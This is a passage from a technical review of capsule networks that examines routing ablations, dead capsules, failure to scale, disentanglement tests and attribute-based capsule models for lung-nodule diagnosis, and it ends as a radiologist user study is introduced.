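Gu and colleagues tested one routing algorithm on digits. In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) had already tested five, including dynamic routing and EM routing, partly on more varied images. They replaced each algorithm with either equal weights on all links or random weights between 0.8 and 1.2, and left the rest of the network unchanged. For the last column of the table, the network used routing during training but equal weights during testing.

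| Routing algorithm | CIFAR-10, equal weights | CIFAR-10, three passes | smallNORB, equal weights | smallNORB, three passes | smallNORB, routing in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing (2017) | 90.86% | 88.41% | 91.93% | 91.11% | 91.39% |
| EM routing (2018) | 93.03% | 92.56% | 90.73% | 91.17% | 91.61% |
| OptimCaps | 93.39% | 93.16% | 91.21% | 90.90% | 90.94% |
| GroupCaps | 91.36% | 91.51% | 90.05% | 90.14% | 89.96% |
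| AttnCaps | 93.20% | 70.27% | 90.73% | 84.01% | 84.10% |

No routing algorithm clearly beat equal weights. Routing's few small leads were within the variation between the three runs of each network, and random weights did about as well as equal ones. Switching routing off after training also made almost no difference, so these networks did not depend on it. On MNIST digits at angles outside the training range, equal weights did better than routing for all five algorithms. For dynamic routing, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with routing and 61.7% with equal weights.

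It is less clear how far these results bear on the original claims. The capsules sat on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have been responsible for most of the performance. For dynamic routing, OptimCaps and AttnCaps, Paik and colleagues also applied global average pooling before the capsules, so routing had little information about how the parts were arranged in the image. The smallNORB accuracies of about 91% are far below the 98.6% that EM routing originally achieved. Paik and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and say they only wanted relative comparisons. They also tried a two-layer network below the capsules, and two to five layers of capsules above the deep network, but neither gave better results.

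In another experiment, Paik and colleagues arbitrarily regrouped the capsules' neurons into new capsules between layers, using the same regrouping each time, and found that the network learned just as well. If the neurons in a capsule jointly described one entity, this should have done some damage. However, the network trained with the new grouping and could have adapted to it, and they mention the result only briefly and without figures.

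They also explain why more passes do not help. In dynamic routing, each pass multiplies a coupling coefficient by the exponential of its agreement and then rescales:

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{c_{ij}\, \exp(\hat{u}_{j|i} \cdot v_j)}{\sum_k c_{ik}\, \exp(\hat{u}_{k|i} \cdot v_k)}$$

A part's coefficients stop changing only if one whole receives everything from it, or if all the wholes that still receive anything from it agree with it equally well. Exact ties are unlikely, so the coefficients drift towards 0 and 1. In the earlier example with two parts and two wholes, the coefficient towards A was 0.97 on the third pass. On the tenth, it would be within one ten-millionth of 1. Paik and colleagues measured this polarisation in trained networks, where most coefficients were near 0 and a few were near 1 after ten passes.

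A coefficient close to 1 depends heavily on the number of passes, which the designer chooses, so an interpreter can't read it as the network's confidence that a part belongs to a whole. Paik and colleagues called for a routing algorithm that provably converges to a state that allows for uncertainty. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) proves that dynamic routing converges, but convergence alone does not solve the problem, because routing can converge to a fully polarised state.

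### Results more favourable to capsules

Lin, Li and Ma (2018), in *On Learning and Learned Representation with Dynamic Routing in Capsule Networks*, also found that too much routing does harm, with seven or more passes making training worse in their network. They suggest that early in training the votes are still meaningless, so strong routing ties the higher capsules to arbitrary parts. The routing coefficients became more decisive as training went on and accuracy rose, as one would expect if the network gradually learned which parts belong together.

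Lin and colleagues also tested whether capsules keep track of position. They trained a capsule network and a similar convolutional network to recognise overlapping digits, then made test sets of 81 images in which one digit stayed still and the other moved up to four steps in each direction, so that its true positions formed a 9×9 grid. They reduced the codes from a middle layer to two dimensions with t-SNE (a method designed to keep similar codes close together) and measured how far the resulting points were from a regular grid. The average distance was 0.313 for the capsule network and 0.394 for the convolutional network.

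This is modest evidence. The reported variances, 0.010 and 0.025, correspond to standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.16, both larger than the difference. The measure, Chamfer distance, matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set regardless of which shift it came from, so a scrambled grid would score as well as a correct one. The test also cannot show whether any single coordinate represents position, because t-SNE uses only the distances between codes, and rotating the codes preserves those distances.

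Lin and colleagues tested transfer by dividing digit pairs into two sets. Each pair, such as 7 and 8, appeared in only one set, but both sets contained every digit. They trained each network on one set, then froze its lower layers and retrained its upper layers on the other set. The capsule network lost little accuracy, while the convolutional network lost a lot. But the convolutional network also did badly when both rounds of training used the same set, so at least part of its loss came from the retraining itself rather than the new combinations.

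Punjabi and colleagues used activation maximisation to examine what the 2017 capsule network had learned about each digit. This method adjusts the pixels of an image to maximise the network's output for a chosen class. For the digit 6, the capsule network produced images with a clear loop and tail, while the convolutional network produced vague ovals. When they trained the capsule network without the reconstruction loss, its images became noisy and much harder to recognise. The convolutional network was also trained without that loss, so the clearer images may be due more to the loss than to capsules. Punjabi and colleagues propose adding it to a convolutional network as a further test.

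Punjabi and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the capsule vectors to see how many directions the network used. Without reconstruction, one or two directions held most of the variance. A strong reconstruction loss spread it more evenly, and routing added only a little to this effect. Punjabi and colleagues count an even spread as good, whereas Gu and colleagues reward concentration. The two measures are compatible because a capsule that describes many factors should use many directions overall, while each factor should affect only a few coordinates.

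In their last experiment, Punjabi and colleagues tried to control a property by changing the vector. They scaled a digit by up to 40% in each direction, found the principal components of the resulting vectors, and moved the original vector along the second component. They then searched directly over pixels for an image that would make the network produce this new vector, so the result did not depend on the decoder. The method worked fairly well for size, vertical position and stroke thickness, but poorly for rotation, where only parts of the digit turned. Each principal component is a combination of coordinates, and Punjabi and colleagues conclude, consistent with the rotation argument, that single capsule values may not control single properties. The 2017 paper had suggested that they do.

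*RobustCaps* (Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2022) reports the strongest result for capsules on harder images. Its network uses group-equivariant convolutions, which apply each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. It weights each vote according to its similarity to the other votes for the same capsule, without a routing loop. The table gives each network's accuracy on test images rotated by any angle and shifted by up to two pixels, after training on images transformed in the same way. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

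| Network | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 capsule network | 84.72% | 59.90% | – |
| Matrix capsules | 82.18% | 55.20% | – |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional) | 93.73% | 81.65% | 52.11% |
| ResNet-34 with equivariant convolutions | 92.81% | 89.10% | 65.92% |
| RobustCaps | 94.07% | 91.36% | 67.18% |

RobustCaps had the best result on nearly every test set, though Venkataraman and colleagues say it was best on all of them. On untransformed FashionMNIST images, the ordinary ResNet-34 was slightly ahead, at 94.38% compared with 94.33%.

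Much of the advantage on the colour photographs comes from the equivariant convolutions. On CIFAR-10, they raised the ResNet's accuracy by 7.5 points, and RobustCaps added 2.3 more. Venkataraman and colleagues attribute the additional 2.3 points to learning how parts and wholes relate, but RobustCaps also differs from the equivariant ResNet in its depth and in the transformations built into its filters. Replacing its vote weights with equal ones, as Paik and colleagues did for the older algorithms, would test that explanation more directly.

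## Measurements inside trained capsule networks

The ablations measured how much each component adds to accuracy, but a network could contain a good parse tree without gaining any accuracy from it. To find out whether the tree exists, researchers have to record which capsules are active for each image and where routing sends their votes. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) recorded both for 121 versions of the 2017 design. They trained 81 networks on shifted MNIST digits and tested them on AffNIST, and trained the other 40 on CIFAR-10. The networks had between one and eight routed steps.

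The measurements tested two requirements. First, an active capsule should represent something in the image, whatever the viewpoint. Second, the coupling coefficients should link parts to wholes in that image, so they should differ between images with different content.

### Routing that hardly depends on the image

For each capsule, Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded the coupling coefficients towards its n targets over many images. They compared the standard deviation of each coefficient with that of an ideal router, which sends everything to a single target and chooses each target equally often. An ideal coefficient is 1 in a fraction 1/n of the images and 0 in the rest. Summed over the targets, the score is

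$$\text{diversity} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{std}(c_i)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

Here is what the score would be for a capsule with four targets:

| Behaviour of the capsule | Standard deviations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to one target, each of the four equally often | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 4 |
| Everything to target 1 or target 2, equally often | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
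| Everything to target 1 every time | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A quarter to each target every time | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The score measures how much the routing varies from image to image, as the last two rows show, although Mitterreiter and colleagues call it the expected number of targets.

The next table gives the results for a network with five capsule layers, averaged over ten training runs. Layer 1 contains the primary capsules and layer 5 the ten digit capsules. A capsule counts as dead if both the average and the spread of its length are below small thresholds.

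| Layer | Capsules | Average length | Active per image | Dead | Diversity of routing to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.95 | 16.0 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.32 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.18 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 10.1 | 3.78 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 3.1 | 0 | – |

Capsules in layers 2 and 3 therefore used fewer than two targets by this measure. Each had 16 possible targets, but the published scores match the other published figures only if n is the number of living targets, about seven for layer 2 and six for layer 3. A capsule with seven targets that sent everything to one of them in 90% of images and to another in the remaining 10% would score 1.71. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing in these layers is almost static. Diversity was higher in the step to the digit capsules, which they attribute to the classification loss acting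 directly on that layer.

Static routing is sometimes appropriate. A capsule for nostrils should always send its vote to the nose capsule, and the tree would still change from image to image if the nostril capsule were active only when nostrils were visible. Two details of the experiment may also have made the routing more static. These networks learn starting values of b that are the same for every image, instead of starting from zero as in the procedure described earlier, and they used ten routing passes instead of three.

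### Capsules that are always or never active

The defence of static routing fails for these networks because all 16 primary capsules were active for every image. If a capsule's length is the probability that a part is present, this means every digit contained all 16 parts. Because the same capsules are active and the links between them barely change, the lower layers form nearly the same tree for every image.

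Higher layers have the opposite problem, which is that many of their capsules are dead. In layer 4, 63% were dead. The share was larger on CIFAR-10, where a five-layer network with 32 capsules in each of its first four layers had 26 dead capsules in layer 3 and 26 in layer 4. The highest share in the published tables is 91%, in a six-layer network trained on digits.

The digit networks recognised 99.2% of ordinary digits with an average of 3.5 active capsules in layer 4, so the combinations of active capsules and the directions of their vectors must distinguish the digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that a layer with fewer active capsules than classes cannot carry separate information about each class. But because there are fewer active capsules than digits, an interpreter cannot treat each capsule in that layer as a node with its own meaning.

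To test the effect of viewpoint, they listed each capsule's length for a set of images and again for transformed copies of them, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists. If a transformation leaves all the activations unchanged, the similarity is 1. If a capsule had lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 for two images, and rotating the images swapped these values, the similarity would be 0.22. The measured similarity fell as the rotation, scaling, shear or shift became stronger, both in the primary capsules and in every intermediate layer.

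The original 2017 network showed the same decline. Its result for shifts is less damaging, because each primary capsule sees only a section of the image and should switch off when its part moves out of that section. This explanation does not apply to the deeper networks, where each primary capsule sees the whole image.

### Why dead capsules stay dead

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a vote û = Wu. The gradients that training uses to change the weights and the capsule are then

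$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_{ij}\, u_i^{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{T}\, g_{ij}$$

The gradient for the weights W is proportional to the capsule u, and the gradient for u is proportional to W. If W and u are single numbers and g is 1, both gradients are 0.5 when W and u are 0.5, 0.01 when they are 0.01, and zero when they are zero. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked capsule lengths during training and found that a capsule whose length reached zero stayed there. The digit capsules avoid this because the margin loss acts directly on their lengths.

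The argument holds only if both quantities are small. A capsule with zero output but large outgoing weights would still receive a gradient, so the argument explains why dead capsules don't recover but leaves open how they became inactive. The softmax is probably part of the cause. A nearly inactive target has an agreement of about zero with every vote, so each routing pass moves weight to targets with positive agreement. In the first two-part example above, the losing whole had a coefficient of 0.03 on the third pass. Because the vote is multiplied by this coefficient before it reaches the target, the vote's gradient also shrinks, and the weights that could revive the target change slowly.

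Mitterreiter and colleagues expect the same problem in other designs whose softmax runs over the higher capsules, but not in transformers, where the softmax runs over the lower units and every higher unit therefore receives a total weight of 1. Competition between higher units does not necessarily cause the problem, though. Slot Attention uses a weighted mean, so a slot with a total share of 0.01 still gets a full-sized input, whereas a capsule that adds up its weighted votes gets a tiny one.

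In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested three other routing methods: EM routing, variational Bayes routing and self-routing, in which a small trained network sets each capsule's coefficients without repeated passes. They added one to ten capsule layers to each design and trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, smallNORB and ImageWoof, a set of photographs of ten dog breeds. As networks became deeper, more capsules died and accuracy fell.

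In a ten-layer EM network trained on ImageWoof, many capsules were active after the first round of training. After 50 rounds, all of them were dead and accuracy was 11.9%, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. A three-layer EM network on MNIST kept its capsules active and reached 98.7% accuracy. Self-routing tolerated extra layers best, though they did not improve it either.

The gradient formula above does not apply exactly to EM routing, where a capsule can have a large pose matrix and a small activation. Everett and colleagues propose a broader cause: all three methods multiply poses or votes by activations at some point, so when activations are small, less information passes through each successive layer.

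Their count of dead capsules is less reliable than their accuracy figures, including the fall to chance. They call a capsule dead if its activation, averaged over all images and positions, is at most 0.01. A capsule that responded at full strength to a nose at one of 100 positions, and nowhere else, would average 0.01 and count as dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues avoid much of this problem by also requiring that a dead capsule's activation vary little.

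Dead capsules do not always reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning* (2024) describes a capsule network with six intermediate layers in which the share of dead capsules rose during training while accuracy stayed at about 76%. With seven intermediate layers, every intermediate capsule died and accuracy dropped to 10%. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network's intermediate capsules are working.

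### Depth, size and the failure to scale

Mitterreiter and colleagues think these faults make the 2017 design unlikely to work beyond small data sets. The best capsule network they cite, a 2019 design with attention-based routing, reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet. The best transformer and convolutional network at the time of their paper reached 90.88% and 90.02%. They add that nobody had shown that the 2017 network itself works on ImageNet.

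Some of the difficulty is size. The vote matrices of the 2017 network have about 1.5 million weights for MNIST, but would need about 44 billion for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 224×224-pixel images, while a transformer uses the same attention matrices for all its vectors, so their size does not grow with the number of vectors.

Mitterreiter and colleagues avoided this growth in their own experiments by using different convolutional layers that let the designer choose the number of primary capsules. Adding depth still did not help. The table gives the best accuracy at each depth.

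| Routed steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffNIST | 88% | 88% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 79% | 77% | 69% | 49% | 43% |

A hierarchy of parts needs several levels, so this is a serious problem for the idea of a parse tree as well as for accuracy. The best results come from networks whose trees could have only one or two levels of links.

The role of routing in the decline is less clear. Mitterreiter and colleagues say that networks with equal weights on all links are more accurate because they use all their capsules. Their AffNIST results support this, since equal weights gave higher accuracy than routing in all 21 of the networks they list. On CIFAR-10, however, equal weights never beat routing, and three of the deeper networks reached only 13% to 21% accuracy with equal weights, compared with 66% to 76% with routing. Routing may therefore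 have helped to train some deep networks, even though many of their capsules died.

A later experiment on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, gave a somewhat better result. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, reached 58.5% accuracy by placing capsules on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. They trained only the capsule part, so the result is only weak evidence about whether capsules can learn features from photographs by themselves.

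### What the coordinates and capsules encode

*Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) tests both disentanglement and the relations between parts and wholes. It covers the 2017 network and matrix capsules with EM routing on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, where the task is to tell male from female faces. The reconstructions and perturbation tests include two newer capsule designs.

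In their perturbation tests on MNIST and SVHN, Tawalbeh and Oramas used a range taken from the data instead of the hand-picked limit of 0.25 that Sabour and colleagues used. They recorded the lowest and highest values for each class. In the 2017 network, the values ran from −0.55 to 0.5 for the digit 5 but only from −0.2 to 0.3 for the digit 2. Tawalbeh and Oramas then replaced each coordinate with 12 values from the widest range found in any class and redrew the digit.

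In the two newer designs, changing a coordinate by up to 0.25 had almost no visible effect, but varying it across the range found in the data rotated and deformed the digits. Someone who tested only the smaller range might conclude that these coordinates encode nothing.

In both the 2017 network and the EM network, changing a single coordinate often changed several properties. For the digits 1 to 4 in MNIST, for example, one coordinate altered both rotation and thickness. The same coordinate could also affect different properties in different digits. Tawalbeh and Oramas conclude that the codes are not disentangled, which fits the argument that a capsule is free to rotate.

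The mixed changes could be a side effect of the test, because a value from the range for 5 may be far outside anything the network produces for a 2. Tawalbeh and Oramas checked this by repeating the test with a separate range for each class, and still found coordinates that changed rotation and thickness together. A value within its class's range can still be unusual in combination with the values of the other 15 coordinates. The researchers judged all these images by eye and did not compute a disentanglement score.

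They next looked for the units that matter to a prediction. In the first convolutional layer, they ranked the filters by average activation, kept the strongest and set the rest to zero. In the primary capsule layer, they ranked capsules by their coupling coefficients. The forward path uses large coefficients towards any class, while the backward path uses only those towards the predicted class. For MNIST and SVHN, they chose 35 filters and 10 primary capsules. The table shows accuracy on test images.

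| Network | Units kept | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | All | 99.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| 2017 network | Forward path | 95.1% | 88.3% | 86.2% | 99.7% |
| 2017 network | Backward path | 78.5% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 99.9% |
| EM routing | All | 98.0% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 72.2% |
| EM routing | Forward path | 97.8% | 78.9% | 85.2% | 65.0% |
| EM routing | Backward path | 97.6% | 78.7% | 85.1% | 71.2% |

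The two CIFAR-10 results above 99% are hard to believe, because removing units should not raise accuracy on new images by 15 points. The evaluation probably leaked information about the correct class. The other results show that a small part of the network can account for most of its accuracy, which would make a person's task easier. They do not show that the coupling coefficients are a good guide to that part, which would require comparing the selected capsules with ten chosen at random.

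Tawalbeh and Oramas also counted how many of the ten selected capsules different classes share. In the 2017 network, the digits 1 and 7 shared four and the digits 3 and 5 shared three, as would be expected if some capsules detected strokes common to both digits. In CelebA, male and female faces shared none, which is hard to reconcile with capsules that detect parts, since both have eyes, a nose and a mouth. The selected capsules seem more likely to detect evidence for one class.

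Finally, they measured whether the parts lie within the whole. They let the activation of only one primary capsule through the network and computed how strongly each pixel affected the prediction to get a heatmap for that capsule. They made a similar heatmap for the class capsule and took the pixels above a threshold as the region of the whole. The overlap score is the share of the primary capsule's heatmap that falls inside this region. In the table, the first number is for a threshold of 0.1 and the second is for 0.5, which leaves a smaller region.

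| Data set | 2017 network, single capsules | 2017 network, 200 capsules combined | EM routing, single capsules | EM routing, 200 capsules combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31% / 3% | 31% / 3% | 22% / 2% | 22% / 2% |
| SVHN | 60% / 6% | 55% / 7% | 52% / 4% | 41% / 3% |
| CelebA | 44% / 4% | 33% / 3% | 52% / 4% | 43% / 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% / 5% | 62% / 4% | 50% / 1% | 42% / 1% |

Tawalbeh and Oramas take the low scores as a sign that the networks may not encode relations between parts and wholes. They also warn that the heatmaps consist of scattered pixels, which lowers this kind of score, and that they examined only the 200 most relevant capsules. The results depend far more on the threshold than on the network. A high score would not prove much either, because a capsule that responded to the whole object would overlap with it as well as one that responded to a part. These heatmaps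 are therefore much weaker evidence against parse trees than the static routing and dead capsules are.

### Attempts to repair the tree

*Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections* (2021) aims to make deep capsule networks trainable by adding connections that let information skip a layer, as in deep convolutional networks. According to Everett and colleagues, accuracy with these connections falls less as layers are added but does not rise, and the 2021 study does not closely examine what happens inside the network.

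Other repairs make the links more decisive. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (2018) notes that dynamic routing can attach an active part to an inactive whole. This can happen because the part's agreement with an inactive whole is about zero, which is higher than its agreement with an active whole whose vector points the other way. If these agreements are 0 and −0.5, the softmax gives the inactive whole 62% of the part's weight.

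The proposed remedy replaces the scalar product with the distance between vote and output, multiplied by a negative number t. The designer decides what coupling coefficient c a part should have when its parent is at distance d<sub>p</sub> and the other wholes are at distance d<sub>o</sub>. For J wholes, this gives

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(c\,(J-1)/(1-c)\right)}{d_p - d_o}$$

The value of t is −7.3 with ten wholes, distances of 0.2 and 0.8, and a target of 0.9. The method produces strong links, but the designer chooses their strength, so these coefficients do not measure the network's confidence either.

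Agreement also becomes more extreme without such a repair. *Neural Network Encapsulation* (2018) reports that, under both dynamic and EM routing, fewer capsules have a cosine similarity near zero as training proceeds, and more are very similar or very dissimilar. Decisive links are therefore easy to obtain, but it is harder to ensure that they are correct.

Renzulli and colleagues tried to simplify the tree. They rounded the coupling coefficients to a few levels and joined the coefficients from all primary capsules to the predicted class into one pattern. For each class, they then computed the entropy of these patterns over the test images. The entropy would be about 10 bits if each of 1,000 images had its own pattern, and 2 bits if the images were split evenly among four patterns.

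A standard capsule network trained on MNIST had an entropy of 9.53 bits, so nearly every image had its own tree. Routing entropy minimisation (REM) shrinks weights that hardly affect the loss until they reach zero. A link with a zero matrix always produces a zero vote, which removes one source of variation. The table shows the results.

| Data set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, REM | Entropy, standard | Entropy, REM | Weights removed |
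|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56% | 99.56% | 9.53 | 4.16 | 86% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.46% | 92.62% | 8.64 | 4.80 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.42% | 79.25% | 6.26 | 4.15 | 81% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.50% | 54.02% | 5.18 | 3.15 | 44% |

On MNIST, the number of patterns per digit fell from 489–1,007 to 9–310. Renzulli and colleagues overlaid the images that shared a pattern and found that some groups had a common feature, such as a similar rotation of the digit 0.

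Despite an apparent contradiction, their diagnosis is compatible with that of Mitterreiter and colleagues, who complain that routing varies too little. Two patterns count as different if even one of 1,152 coefficients falls into a different level, so routing could be nearly the same for two images and still produce two patterns. REM also used the 2017 design with one routed step, while Mitterreiter and colleagues drew their main conclusion from deeper networks. The aims do conflict, because REM makes routing more static, which Mitterreiter and colleagues count as a failure.

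Entropy can also be low for uninformative reasons. A network with a single routing pass has zero entropy. After one round of training, the standard MNIST network had an entropy of 1.83 bits because its coefficients had barely moved from their starting values. Some of REM's improvement may have a similar cause. If all of a primary capsule's votes are zero, its coefficients stay at 0.1 and no longer add any patterns, but the capsule has no real link to any whole.

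The REM results above come from networks without a decoder. When Renzulli and colleagues trained with one, the entropy was almost as high as in the standard network. They suggest that the decoder makes the class capsules encode more about the image. This limits REM's use for interpretation, because the experiments of Gu and colleagues indicate that reconstruction is one of the two components that make capsule coordinates more readable. Adding a decoder after training avoids some of this problem, since perturbation tests on a frozen REM network still changed the digit's appearance in recognisable ways.

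In his thesis, Renzulli extended the method to networks with several capsule layers and drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute to a tree. He describes the resulting relations between parts and wholes as more concise and discriminative.

The 2022 paper's measurements of REM don't compare its trees with labelled parts, so they don't show whether the simpler trees are correct. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) comes closer to testing this. It adds a penalty on the entropy of each capsule's coupling coefficients, which pushes every part towards a single parent. Networks with the penalty detected changes in an image's composition better than other capsule networks did, and convolutional networks did not detect them. Accuracy on smallNORB, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST stayed about the same. The detection results suggest that sharper routing makes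 a network more sensitive to how parts fit together, but a network could detect a changed arrangement without having a capsule for each part.

A direct test would need images in which people have outlined the parts. Tawalbeh and Oramas used such a dataset, CelebAMask-HQ, which marks the regions of a face, but their overlap score compares one layer with the next. With the same images, one could check whether a particular capsule activates only when a nose is visible, whether its heatmap falls on the nose, and whether routing links it to the face capsule.

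## Capsules with named attributes and studies with users

The capsules measured so far had no assigned meaning, so researchers had to work out afterwards what each one represented. Some designers avoid this by training each capsule to match a label that people already understand. Most of this work uses LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Up to four radiologists outlined each lung nodule (a small growth), rated its likelihood of malignancy from 1 to 5, and scored its appearance.

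### X-Caps: one capsule per attribute

*Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) introduced X-Caps, which has one capsule for each of six nodule attributes: subtlety (how easy the nodule is to see), sphericity, margin (how sharp its edge is), lobulation (rounded bulges), spiculation (spikes) and texture (how solid it is). The first layers follow the 2017 capsule network. Each attribute capsule outputs a vector of 16 numbers, and training pushes the vector's length towards the radiologists' average score for that attribute. A final layer uses the six vectors to predict malignancy as a distribution over the five possible ratings. Training fits this distribution to the spread of the radiologists' ratings, so the prediction should be less certain where they disagreed.

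A capsule now represents a property instead of an object, so its incoming links no longer connect parts to a whole. The labels give the vector's length a fixed meaning, but the 16 coordinates can still be rotated, as in the 2017 network.

A nodule can be both lobulated and spiculated, so a lower capsule should not have to choose between the two. LaLonde and colleagues replaced the softmax in dynamic routing with a separate sigmoid for each link:

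$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{1 + \exp(b_{ij})}$$

Suppose a lower capsule has b = 3 towards lobulation and spiculation and b = 0 towards the other four attributes. The softmax gives the first two links 0.45 each, whereas the sigmoid gives them 0.95 each.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. HSCNN and Multi-Crop are three-dimensional convolutional networks. HSCNN also predicts attributes before malignancy, while Multi-Crop predicts only malignancy.

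| Network | Malignancy | Texture | Subtlety | Sphericity | Margin | Lobulation | Spiculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Caps | 86.4 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 75.2 |
| HSCNN | 84.2 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 55.2 | 72.5 | – | – |
| 2017 capsule network | 77.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Multi-Crop | 87.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

X-Caps's large lead over HSCNN on attributes is doubtful. X-Caps gets credit for any score within one point of the radiologists' average, whereas HSCNN's figures are for a two-way choice, as Gallée, Beer and Götz (2023) note in *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information*. The within-one-point rule is also generous, since a network that always answered 3 would be counted right for every nodule with an average score from 2 to 4.

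In ablations, malignancy accuracy fell to 80.7% with the original softmax, 80.3% without reconstruction and 83.1% when the network predicted the average rating instead of the distribution. None of these versions removed the attribute labels, so it is unclear how much of the 9.4-point lead over the 2017 network comes from the labels. LaLonde and colleagues report that training often failed when it started from random weights.

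They say that the weights of the final layer give the exact contribution of each attribute to a diagnosis. The weights do give the contribution of each capsule, but not of its score, because the final layer uses all 16 numbers in the capsule and the score depends only on the vector's length. For example, suppose the first two numbers are (0.6, 0.3) in one spiculation capsule and (0.3, 0.6) in another, and the rest are zero. The two capsules have the same length and so the same score. But if the final layer gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, they contribute 0.6 and 0.3 to the diagnosis. The vector's direction could encode something else, such as the nodule's size, and a radiologist could not tell this from the score alone.

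### iCaps: separating what matters for the class

Attribute labels are expensive, and *iCaps* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tries to do without them. It aims to fix two faults in class capsules: some coordinates describe things irrelevant to the class, and several coordinates can describe the same thing.

Their network gives each image two codes. A capsule network produces c, which should contain everything relevant to the class, and a second encoder produces r, which should contain the rest. A generator draws an image from both codes. During training, the network combines the c of one image with the r of an image from a different class. A classifier must assign the resulting image to the class that c came from, and encoding this image again must return the same r. Another loss term pushes the classes apart in every coordinate of c.

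To reduce overlap, another network receives two generated images that differ in only one coordinate of c and has to identify that coordinate. It can do this only if each coordinate has its own visible effect.

Jung and colleagues measured the split between c and r by training a classifier to predict the class from r alone. If r contains no information about the class, the classifier can only guess. On CelebA, the class is male or female. The other methods in the table also separate class information from the rest.

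| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-VAE | 17.6% | 43.6% | 79.3% |
| ML-VAE | 71.7% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| LORD | 9.9% | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| iCaps | 9.9% | 9.9% | 50.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% |

This is good evidence that r contains little class information, but it does not show that c is free of irrelevant information, which was the original problem. The evidence about c is mainly visual. When Jung and colleagues swapped the codes of two digits, thickness and slant followed r. They claim that iCaps classifies as accurately as other networks, but on SVHN it reached 92.0%, compared with 97.1% for DeepCaps, the capsule network it builds on.

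They tested the overlap penalty mostly by comparing images generated with and without it. They also chose the coordinates' names themselves, after looking at example images. For CelebA, they chose age, hair length, makeup, skin tone, men's fringe, clothes, beard and smiling. Smiling affects this network's output because about two-thirds of the smiling people in the data are women. Finding such a bias is useful, but the names would be more convincing if other people chose the same names for the same images.

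### Proto-Caps: example images for each attribute

A user of X-Caps has to trust that a spiculation score of 4 is right. Gallée and colleagues designed Proto-Caps so that the user can check the score against an image. Proto-Caps has eight attribute capsules, the six from X-Caps plus internal structure and calcification. Each capsule's score comes from its own small linear layer rather than from the length of its vector.

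Proto-Caps also learns two prototypes, or typical capsule vectors, for each possible score of each attribute. One loss term pulls a nodule's vector towards the nearest prototype with the correct score, and another pushes it away from prototypes with other scores. Every ten rounds of training, the network replaces each prototype with the most similar vector from a real training nodule and stores that nodule's image. For a new nodule, it finds the nearest prototype for each attribute, reports that prototype's score and shows its image.

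The malignancy prediction also uses the nearest prototypes in place of the nodule's own vectors. This closes most of the gap in X-Caps, because each capsule can pass on only which of its 8 to 12 prototypes is nearest, so two nodules with the same eight nearest prototypes always get the same prediction.

Proto-Caps reached 93.0% accuracy on malignancy and an average of 92% across the eight attributes, again within one point. The average includes 99.8% for internal structure, which means little because nearly all nodules have a score of 1 for that attribute. The prototypes did not improve malignancy accuracy, which was 93.7% without them and 93.9% when the network learned them but did not use them for its predictions. Any benefit from the prototypes must therefore come from how they help the user.

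### Six radiologists and 36 nodules

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested this with six radiologists from the hospital in Ulm where the model was developed. Four were senior doctors with more than nine years of experience, and two were assistants with three years or less. Five classified lung nodules every day and the sixth every week.

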